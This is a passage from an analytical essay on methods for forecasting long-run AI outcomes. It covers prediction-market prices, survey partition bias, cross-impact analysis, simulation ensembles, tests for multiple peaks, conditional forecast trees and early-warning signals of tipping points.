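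In both Manifold markets, the combined chance of Futurama and AI-Dystopia is 45%, and the main difference is in the odds that much more powerful AIs would be kind to us. The matching totals are probably a coincidence, because the smaller market's total has varied widely. It was 49% with 44 traders, 31% with 51, and 56% with 55. Between the last two readings, AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7%, and it has since risen to 6%. It's hard to think of any news that could justify these changes.

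In most markets, traders could profit by correcting such prices, but here they would have to wait until 2150, when both markets resolve. A trader could bet on Paperclipalypse in the market where it trades at 7% and against it in the one where it trades at 30%. This would cost 77 mana and return 100 if both markets resolve the same way, a profit of 30% over about 124 years, or 0.2% a year. The creator of the larger market acknowledges that 2150 is too late for people who want to make a profit. A bet on Paperclipalypse alone is even less attractive, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. The only way to gain from it is to sell it earlier to somebody who thinks doom is more likely. One commenter gave roughly this reason for betting in such a market at all.

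It also isn't clear what the traders are predicting. Manifold's moderators will settle the larger market according to their opinions in 2150. The creator of the smaller one calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, and intends to use the market's prices as a guide when settling it. Traders there have reason to predict what other traders will think, perhaps more than what AI will do. The creator may also divide the payout among several worlds if the result is an edge case. That seems reasonable, but it means that a price of 30% could represent either a 30% chance of one world or a mixture that is 30% like it.

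Metaculus avoids some of these problems because forecasters there don't tie up money for a century. But its question resolves in 2050, which the creator of the larger Manifold market thinks may be too early. A world that looks like Futurama on January 1, 2050, could still be on its way to Singularia.

### How the list affects the answers

All five Metaculus figures are between 11.8% and 27.1%, not far from the 20% that each world would get if forecasters divided their probability equally. Forecasters may not know which world is most likely. The figures could also come from averaging, since five people who were each certain of a different world would produce an average of 20% for each. Or seeing the five worlds in a list could have led forecasters to divide their probability more evenly.

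When people divide probability among categories, they tend to drift towards giving each category an equal share. Fox and Clemen described this bias in 2005 and called it partition dependence. The description of Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence* includes a warning to traders about the same bias, which leads people to give a possibility more probability when it is split into many subcategories and another is left whole.

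A simple model has each answer combine what the person believes with an equal share:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w/k

Here k is the number of categories and w is the strength of the drift, from 0 (none) to 1 (the person always divides the probability equally). Suppose an invented forecaster with a w of 0.3 believes that AI-Fizzle has a 10% chance, Futurama and AI-Dystopia 30% each, and Singularia and Paperclipalypse 15% each. When a survey lists the usual five worlds, she answers 13%, 27%, 27%, 16.5% and 16.5%, fairly close to the Metaculus figures. In the rows below, her beliefs stay the same and only the list changes.

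| List | AI-Fizzle | Futurama and AI-Dystopia together | Singularia and Paperclipalypse together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual five worlds | 13% | 54% | 33% |
| Futurama and AI-Dystopia merged into one | 14.5% | 49.5% | 36% |
| Singularia and Paperclipalypse each split into three | 10% | 49% | 41% |
| Futurama and AI-Dystopia each split into three | 10% | 62% | 28% |

Someone could therefore list several kinds of utopia and extinction to suggest that the future is all or nothing, or several kinds of muddling through to suggest that it isn't, without saying anything false.

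The 2023 AI Impacts survey offers slight evidence that answers drift towards an even split across the categories offered. Researchers gave an average of 9% to an extremely bad outcome when it was one of five options. They gave an average of 16.2% when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, which is in effect a choice between two categories. Drift would pull the first answer towards 20% and the second towards 50%. If drift explained the whole difference, the weight on the even split (w) would be 0.24 and the average belief would be about 5.5%.

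But this explanation can't be right as it stands. With a w of 0.24, even somebody who thought doom impossible would answer 12% to the direct question, yet at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less. Perhaps only some people are affected, or perhaps the questions differ in substance. For instance, some researchers may not think that losing power to machines would be extremely bad. AI Impacts' *FAQ* emphasizes that its four versions of the question got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The medians look robust, but the means vary more, and people usually quote the means when they want a larger number.

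### Asking for the whole forecast

A survey could measure the drift by randomly assigning people different lists. It should describe outcomes in factual terms, as in the earlier example, where the three regions for 2150 depended on how many people are alive and how many of them live below today's Swiss standard of living.

One group of respondents would see just those three regions. A second group would see the middle region split into three, according to whether 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, or more than half of people live below that standard. A third group would instead see the bottom region split into no survivors, fewer than 100 million survivors, and 100 million to a billion survivors. Every respondent would divide 100% among the same futures, so without any drift, the total for the middle region should be about the same in all three groups.

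If w is 0.3, people who see the middle region split into three will give it 12 points more than people who see the bottom region split, whatever they believe. A sample as large as AI Impacts' latest one would have about 527 people in each group. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two groups would typically vary by about 2 points through chance, so a 12-point effect would be easy to detect. Researchers could then estimate the strength of the drift and correct for it, or at least publish the results for several lists side by side.

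Even then, three or five numbers per person are too few to show most gaps. Researchers would do better to ask first for the probability that nobody is alive in 2150, then give each respondent 20 tokens, each worth 5% of the remaining probability, to place along a scale of living standards. The positions on the scale would need concrete descriptions so that everyone understood them the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used severity levels with detailed descriptions of physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss, and effects on rights, democracy and wellbeing. A survey of long-run outcomes would need equally careful descriptions of the good end of the scale.

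Researchers should then calculate how much probability each respondent gives to middle outcomes, and report how those amounts vary from person to person. An average of 40% could mean that nearly everyone gives them about 40%, or that 60% of people give them nothing and the rest give them 100%. Asking only for low, central and high estimates wouldn't be enough, because someone who expects either disaster or abundance, with equal odds, has no sensible central estimate.

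## Generating futures from models and looking for clusters

Most surveys cover futures that somebody has already named. An analyst can instead describe how the important factors influence one another, generate many futures from that description, and look for clusters afterwards. The description may be a table she fills in by hand or a simulation she runs thousands of times. In either case, the clusters can result from her own choices.

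### Grids of possible futures

In morphological analysis, the analyst lists the factors that matter, gives each a few possible states, and forms every combination of one state per factor. She then marks each pair of states that can't occur together and deletes every combination that contains such a pair. The Centre for Future Generations did something similar with its 512 combinations of nine factors with two states each.

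Deleting a single pair of settings, such as "research automated, no clear front-runner", removes 128 of the 512 combinations. There are 144 such pairs, and an analyst who deletes the right nine is left with just two futures, one with every switch on and one with every switch off. She can do this by ruling out "first on, second off", "second on, third off" and so on, ending with "ninth on, first off". Turning on any switch then forces all the others on.

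Those nine pairs may be unlikely rather than impossible. If each had a 5% chance and no two could occur together, the deleted futures would have a combined probability of 45%. The grid would show only two opposite outcomes, even though mixtures of the two had nearly half the probability.

### Scoring how factors influence each other

Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, uses scores instead of vetoes. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from the University of Stuttgart institute where he developed it, recommends this kind of method for topics that are too complex to work out in one's head but that people understand only qualitatively. AI's effect on society seems to fit that description. The method has four steps:

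1. Choose the factors and their possible states.
2. Score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. According to Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the scores can come from published research, experts or the analyst's own experience.
3. For each combination of states, add up the scores that every state receives from the other factors.
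4. Keep the combination if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total.

The main teaching example in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) is an imaginary country with 486 possible combinations, ten of which are internally consistent. The book's oil price matrix has three consistent combinations, and a matrix for an emerging country has only one.

A smaller example has two factors. AI safety rules can be strict or lax, and serious AI accidents can be rare or frequent. Strict rules score +2 for rare accidents and −2 for frequent ones, and these scores are reversed for lax rules. The effect of accidents on the rules is less obvious. Voters might take rare accidents as proof that strict rules work, and frequent accidents as proof that rules are useless. Or frequent accidents might frighten voters into demanding strict rules, while rare accidents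 make them careless.

| Influences | Consistent futures |
|---|---|
| Strict rules and rare accidents favor each other, and so do lax rules and frequent accidents | Strict and rare; lax and frequent |
| Rules affect accidents, but accidents don't affect rules | Strict and rare; lax and frequent |
| Neither affects the other | All four combinations |
| Strict rules make accidents rare, but rare accidents make rules lax | None |

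In the top row, the combination of strict rules and rare accidents stays because each state has a higher total than its alternative. Strict rules give rare accidents +2 and frequent accidents −2, and rare accidents give strict rules +2 and lax rules −2. When neither factor affects the other, every total is zero, so all the combinations stay. In the bottom row, every combination contains a state whose alternative has a higher total, so none stays.

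The top two rows leave the same two futures, although only one of the rows has any feedback. So finding two consistent futures doesn't show that a feedback loop drives the world towards one or the other.

### What happens to the middle

Weimer-Jehle compares consistent scenarios to heavy objects resting in valleys, which makes them sound like attractors. We can test the comparison by letting both factors vary continuously. Let r be the strictness of the rules, from −1 (lax) to 1 (strict), and let s be safety, from −1 (frequent accidents) to 1 (rare ones). If they reinforce each other, a simple model is

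dr/dt = tanh(ks) − r

ds/dt = tanh(kr) − s

Each factor moves towards a level that depends on the other, and k is the strength of that influence. The system is at rest when r = s = tanh(kr). If k is 1 or less, this happens only at zero, so the world settles on moderately strict rules and occasional accidents. If k is 1.5, zero is unstable and the system settles at about 0.86 or −0.86.

Two mutually reinforcing factors therefore have two attractors only if the reinforcement is strong enough. CIB gives the same two extreme futures however weak the reinforcement is, because its result depends only on which total is higher, so totals of 1 and −1 give the same result as totals of 3 and −3.

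Now suppose that voters respond to accidents by tightening the rules. The top equation becomes dr/dt = −tanh(ks) − r, and the midpoint is the only resting point, stable for every positive k. The continuous model therefore has exactly one consistent future in this case, while CIB had none because its grid had no state for the midpoint.

The analyst could add "moderate rules" and "occasional accidents" as states, but she would then be deciding in advance that intermediate cases exist. Even with many more states, the method couldn't reveal a true continuum. Weimer-Jehle lists discrete states among the method's limitations. He also cautions that CIB studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself.

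CIB also doesn't assign probabilities to the futures it keeps. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a problem for assessing risk, because people usually want a risk estimate that may be too high but not too low. In the imaginary country, CIB discards 476 combinations, some of which might still happen, and these could include the most dangerous ones.

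### Running a model thousands of times

In a simulation, factors can take any value in a range. The analyst writes equations that turn these factors into outcomes, and gives each uncertain factor a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for every factor, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. The outcomes together are called an ensemble. If most of them fall into a few separate clusters that nobody deliberately built in, the analyst may have learned something new about her model.

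Scenario discovery is a way to pick scenarios out of an ensemble of model runs. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines such a scenario as a set of future states of the world in which a proposed policy misses its goals. The analyst marks every run as a success or a failure. An algorithm then looks for a "box", a combination of input ranges that contains many failures and few successes. The analyst checks what share of all failures the box contains and what share of the runs in the box are failures. If both are high, she names the box. Bryant and Lempert described a version in 2010 in which people work with the computer to choose the boxes.

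For example, suppose a government plans to pay pensions from a tax on wages, and the plan works only if workers receive at least 30% of national income. The plan fails in 2,500 of 10,000 runs. The algorithm finds a box of 2,200 runs with fast automation and little investment, and the plan fails in 2,000 of them. The box therefore contains 80% of the failures, and 91% of its runs are failures. "Fast automation, little investment" is a useful scenario for anyone in charge of pensions.

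Scenario discovery can produce a well-defined scenario even if the outcomes have no clusters. If the workers' share were spread evenly from 20% to 60% across the ensemble, a quarter of the runs would still fall below 30%, and the algorithm could find the same box. If the plan needed a share of 35% instead of 30%, 3,750 runs would fail and the box would probably be bigger.

An online guide to *scenario discovery*, as the method is called, says it can help identify tipping points. In this kind of planning, a tipping point usually means the conditions under which a plan stops meeting its goals. The pension plan reaches one when the workers' share falls from 30.1% to 29.9%, even though the economy hardly changes.

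### What current AI models produce

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an ensemble of this kind. It mainly projects how far AI can automate and speed up AI software research. It tracks milestones such as an Automated Coder, which could replace an AI project's entire coding staff, and superintelligence, which would be much better than the best people at nearly all mental work. In some runs, the final stage takes only months. In others, the acceleration dies down and superintelligence arrives only after computing power increases.

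With Eli Lifland's choice of inputs, the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is 26% within one year and 43% within three. The results could be tested for clusters, but these would be clusters of speeds, because the model doesn't include people's incomes, votes or deaths.

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025), an economic model whose results relate more directly to people's lives. In the model, investment buys chips and research that allow AI to do more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment. The results cover world output, consumption, investment, the size of the largest AI training run, and the share of tasks that AI can do, but not wages, prices or interest rates.

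As in Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household does all the consuming, so GATE can't show how the gains are divided. A benevolent planner makes the investment decisions, so companies can't race one another. Because the model is about growth in an economy with people in it, none of its runs end in extinction or an AI takeover. Even a million runs would include no such catastrophes, but that wouldn't be evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

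GATE also offers only two settings for people whose jobs AI takes over, who either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labor force for good. If an analyst ran half the ensemble with each setting, output might well form two clusters, but the clusters would come from the choice of setting. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out the cases in between, in which people retrain, search for work or move.

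GATE leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which excludes some explosive futures and may remove a cluster. It does so partly because including the effect would often make growth accelerate without limit, which is mathematically hard to handle in a model where a planner maximizes consumption over time. Epoch AI says the omission may make GATE's estimates too conservative. It also wants to use a broader model to check whether growth levels off after full automation, as models like GATE often predict.

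Despite these limits, GATE can still be useful to economists who want to know how fast investment might grow under given assumptions. But Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) says the model still needs calibration with real-world data and further tuning to give realistic predictions. For now, the shape of its output is weak evidence even about the economic future.

### Tests for more than one peak

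Even if a model's output includes an outcome we care about, the analyst needs to tell real peaks from the small bumps that appear in any random sample. The dip test (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985, *The Dip Test of Unimodality*) uses a curve that shows what share of the runs falls at or below each outcome. With one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, but a second peak makes it steepen again.

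The dip is the largest vertical distance between the actual curve and the closest curve with one peak. It is zero if the distribution has one peak, and can reach 0.25 if half the probability is at one point and half at another. If we spread each bin's futures evenly across the bin, Forecaster B from the first section has a dip of zero, Forecaster C about 0.03, and Forecaster A about 0.16.

To judge whether a dip could be due to chance, the analyst compares it with the dips in random samples from a flat distribution. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the flat one because, in large samples, no other distribution with at most one peak is so easily mistaken for one with several. One flat sample in 20 has a dip above roughly 0.05 with 100 runs, or above about 0.005 with 10,000 runs. So the two peaks in C's forecast could easily go unnoticed in a sample of 100, but would be unmistakable in a sample of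 10,000 from the same forecast.

Skeptric's blog post *Dip Statistic for Multimodality* explains that Silverman's test counts the peaks in a smoothed curve, and that the difficulty is choosing how much to smooth. To make the curve, the analyst places a bell curve on each run's outcome and adds the bell curves together. Very narrow bell curves give almost every run its own peak, and very wide ones merge them all into one. For instance, runs at 20 and 60 merge once the standard deviation reaches 20, because two equal bell curves form a single peak when their centers are at most two standard deviations apart.

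The test finds the smallest smoothing width that leaves one peak. The analyst then draws new samples from that smoothed curve and checks how often they need at least as much smoothing to show one peak. If they rarely do, she concludes that the original distribution probably has more than one peak. She can repeat this to test for more than two peaks, more than three and so on.

Like any count of peaks, both tests depend on the choice of axis and ignore how much probability lies between the peaks. A modeler can also always do more runs, and with enough of them even a trivial dip will pass. It is better to report the size of the dip and the probability of the middle region.

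### More runs of the same model

In 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, improvements in AI's research judgment alone are enough to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. The random error in this figure would be about one percentage point either way with 10,000 runs, and a tenth of a point with a million.

Running a model more times reduces the error in calculating what the model implies. It can't show whether the equations describe the world, because the extra runs add no data about the world. AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. If a guess is wrong, a million runs will produce a precise but wrong answer.

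Varying a model's inputs over wide ranges helps when the guesses about them are bad, but it doesn't add mechanisms the model lacks. Epoch AI says of GATE that such analyses "cannot fully address deeper structural limitations". For example, GATE uses one representative household, so it can't show inequality between households, whatever the inputs.

### Changing the equations

AI Futures Project's revisions show how much the equations can matter. With middling inputs, its older model predicted a superhuman coder (an AI at least as productive as a greatly enlarged team of top programmers) in January 2027. The new one predicts December 2031. About two of these five years came from revised inputs. The other three came from changes to the model, such as allowing for diminishing returns to research and for the computing power that experiments need. A bug also accounted for part of the difference.

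The revised model also makes takeoff less "binary". It gives less probability to very fast and very slow takeoffs because it allows the supply of computing power to grow. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still lead to superintelligence as more chips arrive. So at least some of the earlier split came from leaving out growth in computing power.

Lifland then used his judgment to adjust the results for things the new model still omits, such as AI's help in designing and making chips. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within one year of an Automated Coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The probability of a takeoff lasting one to three years therefore rose from 17% to 30%. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that, at this stage, disputes over how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about the values of the inputs.

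So the most informative check on a gap between clusters is to change the equations and the input distributions and see whether the gap remains. The earlier S-curve, which turns a safety margin into the share of important decisions that people make, illustrates this. Suppose the margin is the sum of nine uncertain inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Version of the model | Probability that people's share is between 0.1 and 0.9 |
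|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 86% |
| Correlation of 0.3 between any two inputs | 57% |
| All inputs move together | 37% |
| Independent inputs, S-curve three times as steep | 37% |
| All inputs move together, S-curve three times as steep | 13% |
| Any of the above, but laws keep the share between 0.2 and 0.8 | 100% |

Every input has the same distribution in every row, yet the probability of a middling share ranges from 13% to 100%. A million runs would estimate the probability in each row to within about 0.1 percentage points, but wouldn't help anyone decide which row is right.

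Correlations between inputs are easy to overlook because charting each input separately doesn't show them. The AI Futures Project assumes that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in research judgment, which is partly why early takeoffs in its model also tend to be fast. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because a later takeoff might be extremely fast if enough computing power has accumulated by then. The runs would fall in different places if the correlation were reversed.

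For a real forecast, the analyst should fix the outcome, the date and the middle region before running any model. She should build versions of the model that differ on the points people dispute, such as whether AI speeds up research in every field, whether laws can preserve human control, and who owns the machines. Where a model offers two extremes, she should add settings between them. In GATE, she would add a version in which half of displaced workers find other tasks.

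She should report the probability of the middle region separately for each version, because pooling them can create new clusters. For example, with Kokotajlo's inputs, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034 if the length of the tasks AI can do grows exponentially, and about five years earlier if it grows faster than exponentially. Pooling equal numbers of runs from both versions could produce two peaks simply because he has two candidates for one equation.

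If the middle region stays almost empty across versions of the model, the gap doesn't depend on any single assumption that the analyst varied. If it fills up whenever one particular assumption changes, people who disagree about clusters know which assumption to argue about. However, this doesn't test assumptions that all the versions share. For example, fifty growth models could agree perfectly, but if each has only one household, which cannot die, we would learn nothing from them about inequality or extinction. It would therefore help if people who expect a different answer built some of the versions.

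## Testing the two views against events

History will happen only once, so the world in 2150 will be a single outcome, and one outcome cannot show whether the possibilities fell into a few groups or along a continuum. If the future turns out wonderfully, people who expected either utopia or extinction will say they were right. So will people who expected a wide range of outcomes, because their range included a wonderful one.

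Forecasters of nuclear war already have this problem. In 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 34 forecasters how likely it was that anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers for the 25 years that followed. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had given an average of 11%, and the other forecasters 18%. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in those years, an outcome to which the specialists had given 89% and the others 82%, so the result favors the specialists by only about 1.09 to 1. The true risk could have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had about a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war.

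### What one result can show

We can do the same calculation for AI. Forecaster A from the first section puts 45% on the lowest fifth of a scale, 45% on the highest fifth and 10% on everything between. A new forecaster, D, puts 20% on each fifth. A result in the middle three fifths would favor D by 6 to 1, because D gave that region 60% and A gave it 10%. A result in the highest or lowest fifth would favor A by only 45 to 20, or 2.25 to 1. Someone who initially thought A and D equally likely to be right would be 86% confident in D after a middle result, but only 69% confident in A after an extreme one.

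A can't gain much by being bolder. If she put 50% at each end and nothing between, an extreme result would favor her by just 2.5 to 1, since D never thought extreme results unlikely. (If the extreme result is extinction, nobody will be around to record it.)

Stronger evidence requires several questions, and the logarithmic score makes it easy to combine them. A forecaster's score on a question is −ln(f), where f is the probability she gave to what happened, so lower is better. For an extreme result, A scores 0.80 and D scores 1.61, a gap of 0.81 in A's favor, which is the logarithm of 2.25. For a middle result, the gap is 1.79 in D's favor, which is the logarithm of 6. Adding the gaps is the same as multiplying the odds, so a total of 3.0 corresponds to odds of 20 to 1.

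Suppose A and D make these same forecasts about several unrelated questions. If A's probabilities are right, each question moves the total in her favor by an average of

0.9 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 1.79 = 0.55

If D's are right, each moves it in D's favor by an average of

0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75

At those rates, the odds reach 20 to 1 after between five and six questions if A is right, and after about four if D is. Luck also matters, so the odds reach 20 to 1 in favor of the right forecaster within six questions about 66% of the time if A is right, and 71% of the time if D is.

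But AI questions are usually related. The answers to six questions about how much of the work in six occupations AI will do by 2035 may all depend on whether AI progress stalls. If the answers are certain to come out the same way, six extreme results count as only one, so they favor A by 2.25 to 1 instead of about 130 to 1. As a rough guide, n questions with a correlation of ρ between any two count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty questions count as about three, and even a thousand count as less than three and a half. Adding a question whose answer depends on a different cause therefore helps more than adding another one about jobs.

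### Questions that resolve sooner

A forecaster who is right about 2035 could still be wrong about 2150. She can connect the two dates with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of the distant outcome if some nearer event happens and the probability if it doesn't.

Conditional forecasts can also reveal disagreements that a single probability doesn't show. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both see an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. The first thinks the country has a 20% chance of surviving that long, and a 90% chance of getting the weapons if it does. The second gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the weapons if it does. If it becomes clear that North Korea will survive, the first person's forecast rises to 90% and the second's only to 20%. Likewise, two people who both give a 40% chance to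 a middling world in 2150 may expect very different events before then.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock for scenario planning. For each scenario, planners would write questions whose answers show early whether the world is heading towards it.

Such questions are hard to find. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method of finding them. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), usually for about an hour. Each person estimated the chance that AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 before 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions.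 Eight superforecasters, all skeptical about extinction, spent about a minute on each, and the team used their answers to help cut the list to 13. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 worried experts answered some of them.

McCaslin and colleagues value a question by how much its answer would improve a person's expected logarithmic score on the extinction question. They express this as a percentage of the improvement from learning whether extinction happens. The same measure works for other outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives the middle region for 2150 a 40% chance. She thinks a certain event in 2035 has an even chance of happening, and she would raise her forecast to 60% if it happens and lower it to 20% if it doesn't. Learning whether it happens would remove only about 13% of her uncertainty on average, even though her forecast would move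 20 percentage points either way.

The interviews produced questions due by 2030 that were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. But even the question most informative to them removed only 6.3% of their uncertainty. It was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without the world responding effectively. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would prevent many people from voting, traveling or using their own money. It removed 3.6%, mostly because of one person, who gave this a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

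The experts gave extinction a 17% chance on average. Learning whether an aligned AGI would exist by 2070 removed 14.7% of their uncertainty, more than any other question did, but 0.4% of the superforecasters'. These rankings are tentative because the samples were tiny and no difference between questions was statistically significant.

A tree about extinction also can't settle whether outcomes form clusters, because it doesn't cover what happens if people survive. To address this dispute, the tree's final question should be about the middle region in 2150. Even then, we can score only the forecasts of nearer events, and how those events bear on 2150 is still a matter of opinion. We can at least check whether people change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets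 anyone forecast extinction conditional on four of those questions.

### Signs to look for

The easiest claim to test is that the world moves towards one of a few stable states. In the earlier fork model, similar countries on opposite sides of the ridge become less alike, different countries on the same side become more alike, and countries leave the middle. So we need to look at which gaps between countries grow, not just whether the average gap does.

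| What to watch | If there are a few stable states | If there is a continuum |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with slightly different shares of automated work | Some pairs drift far apart and others merge | Small differences stay small or fade |
| Organizations where people and AI share decisions | Most soon tip to one side | Many keep sharing, in different proportions |
| A two-year shortage of chips | Some countries don't go back to their old path afterwards | Most go back |
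| Slightly stricter safety rules | No lasting effect in most places, a large one in a few | Somewhat fewer accidents in most places |

All of these signs can have other causes. A country might fail to return to its old path after a chip shortage because the shortage bankrupted its AI companies. The unit of measurement also matters. If two countries have incomes of $50,000 and $55,000 and both grow by 5% a year, the gap widens from $5,000 to about $8,100 in ten years, even though the richer country is still 10% richer. Researchers should therefore compare shares or ratios.

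A lock-in that preserves whatever arrangements it finds would look like a continuum in every row, although the results would be permanent.

### Warnings before a tipping point

If there is a tipping point ahead, we may be able to detect it before we reach it. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, explains that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In the same way, a nudged marble takes longer to roll back to the bottom of a bowl as the bowl gets shallower, and further nudges arrive before it has settled.

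In the fork model, a small disturbance around an attractor at x fades at the rate k = 3x² − r. With r = 3, the lower attractor disappears at x = −1, where k is zero. Suppose small random shocks arrive at regular intervals of length Δt. If y is the distance from the attractor at one observation, the distance at the next is approximately

ay + shock, where a = e^(−kΔt)

Here a is also the correlation between successive observations. If the shocks have variance σ², the variance of the distance is σ²/(1 − a²). As k falls to zero, a rises to 1 and this variance becomes very large. The table shows what happens as the push towards automation, h, approaches its critical value of 2, with shocks every 0.1 units of time.

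| Push, h | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | Correlation between successive observations | Variance, compared with h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 3.4 |
| 1.99 | 1.96 | 0.97 | 10.3 |

Scheffer and colleagues describe other signs too. The fluctuations may become lopsided, or the system may flicker between two states before it settles in the new one.

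These signals occur in nature. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Lenton (2011) notes that scientists have also found slowing before abrupt changes, both in climate models and in records of ancient climates.

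For AI, we could watch how quickly companies return to their usual staffing after a disruption, such as a short strike during which AI covers for staff. If they take less than a month one year but six months a few years later, the mostly human way of working may be close to a tipping point.

However, these signals can fail. A large enough shock can push a system into another basin without any gradual approach. A war might do this, as might a new AI model that can suddenly do a whole job. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) also describes abrupt changes with no slowing beforehand. In one model of a food chain, slightly more random variation in the environment wipes out the top predator, with no warning in the variance of the populations. In another model, the variance falls as the collapse approaches. The signals can also raise a false alarm, because recovery can slow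 down before a change that is smooth and easy to reverse.

Short records are also a problem. With ten yearly observations, chance typically moves an estimated correlation of 0.55 up or down by about 0.26, so we couldn't tell the top row of the table from the row below it. The method also assumes that conditions change more slowly than the economy recovers from disturbances. If cheap chips pushed h from 0 to 2 within a single unit of time, the economy would reach the tipping point before we could observe many recoveries. AI may well change this fast. In the simple model of AI research, growth can speed up without any stable state to recover to, which leaves no recovery to measure.

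A warning signal would therefore be only modest evidence of a tipping point. If signals appeared before 70% of tipping points and in 30% of comparable periods without one, seeing a signal would multiply the odds of a tipping point by about 2.3. One extreme result favors Forecaster A about as strongly.

### The twin peaks in national incomes

Economists have had a better chance to test whether outcomes cluster, because they could study more than a hundred countries at once. In the 1990s, Danny Quah measured each country's income against the world average and calculated how often countries moved between income classes from one year to the next. When he projected those movements forward, many countries ended up rich and many poor, with fewer in the middle, a pattern he called "twin peaks". In 1997, Marco Bianchi applied Silverman's test for the number of peaks in a distribution to national incomes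 and found one peak in 1970 but two in 1980 and 1989.

The long-run forecast was fragile. In 2001, Michael Kremer, Alexei Onatski and James Stock repeated this kind of projection using movements over five years instead of one. They found that 72% of countries would eventually reach the top class, though only after a long transition. An invented example shows how forecasts can differ so much. If 3% of poor countries become rich each decade and 3% of rich countries become poor, half of all countries are rich in the long run. If only 1% of rich countries become poor each decade, three quarters of all countries are rich in the long run. Among 50 rich countries over 30 years, four or five would become poor at the higher rate and one or two at the lower rate, so a few unusual cases could greatly change the forecast.

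Later findings depended on what researchers counted. In 2008, Daniel Henderson, Christopher Parmeter and Robert Russell still found evidence of more than one peak in countries' output per worker. But Xavier Sala-i-Martin counted people instead of countries and found that the twin peaks were disappearing by the late 1990s, largely because so many people in Asia had become richer. In 2021, Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian reported that poor countries had on average been catching up with rich ones since the 1990s. So the peaks were probably real for a time, at least among countries, but they were weak evidence that countries would stay rich or poor forever.

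Researchers could study AI in the same way. Each year, they could plot the share of income that goes to workers, or the share of important decisions that people make, for every country and see whether fewer countries fall in the middle. They should choose the measure and decide whether to weight countries by population before they see the results. They should also follow individual countries, because the distribution can keep two peaks even while countries move from one to the other.

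Countries that buy the same AI models and copy one another's laws would count as far fewer than 190 independent cases. We also couldn't learn much about extinction from national data, because extinction would end every country's record at once.

### How accurate long-range forecasts are

These tests need forecasts made at least a decade ahead, and people have rarely checked how accurate such forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score.

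Tetlock's forecasts are an exception. In 1988 and 1997, he asked a few dozen people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked which countries' borders would change. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions.

Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers mainly with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. When specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, expertise didn't help: specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092. Accuracy declined in both areas as forecasts looked further ahead,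 but about 2.5 times as fast for borders.

Another way to measure skill is to pair an event that happened with one that didn't, and check how often a forecaster gave the higher probability to the one that happened. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists did so 97% of the time in 25-year nuclear forecasts, and generalists 89%. The paper also suggests that most of the questions were fairly easy.

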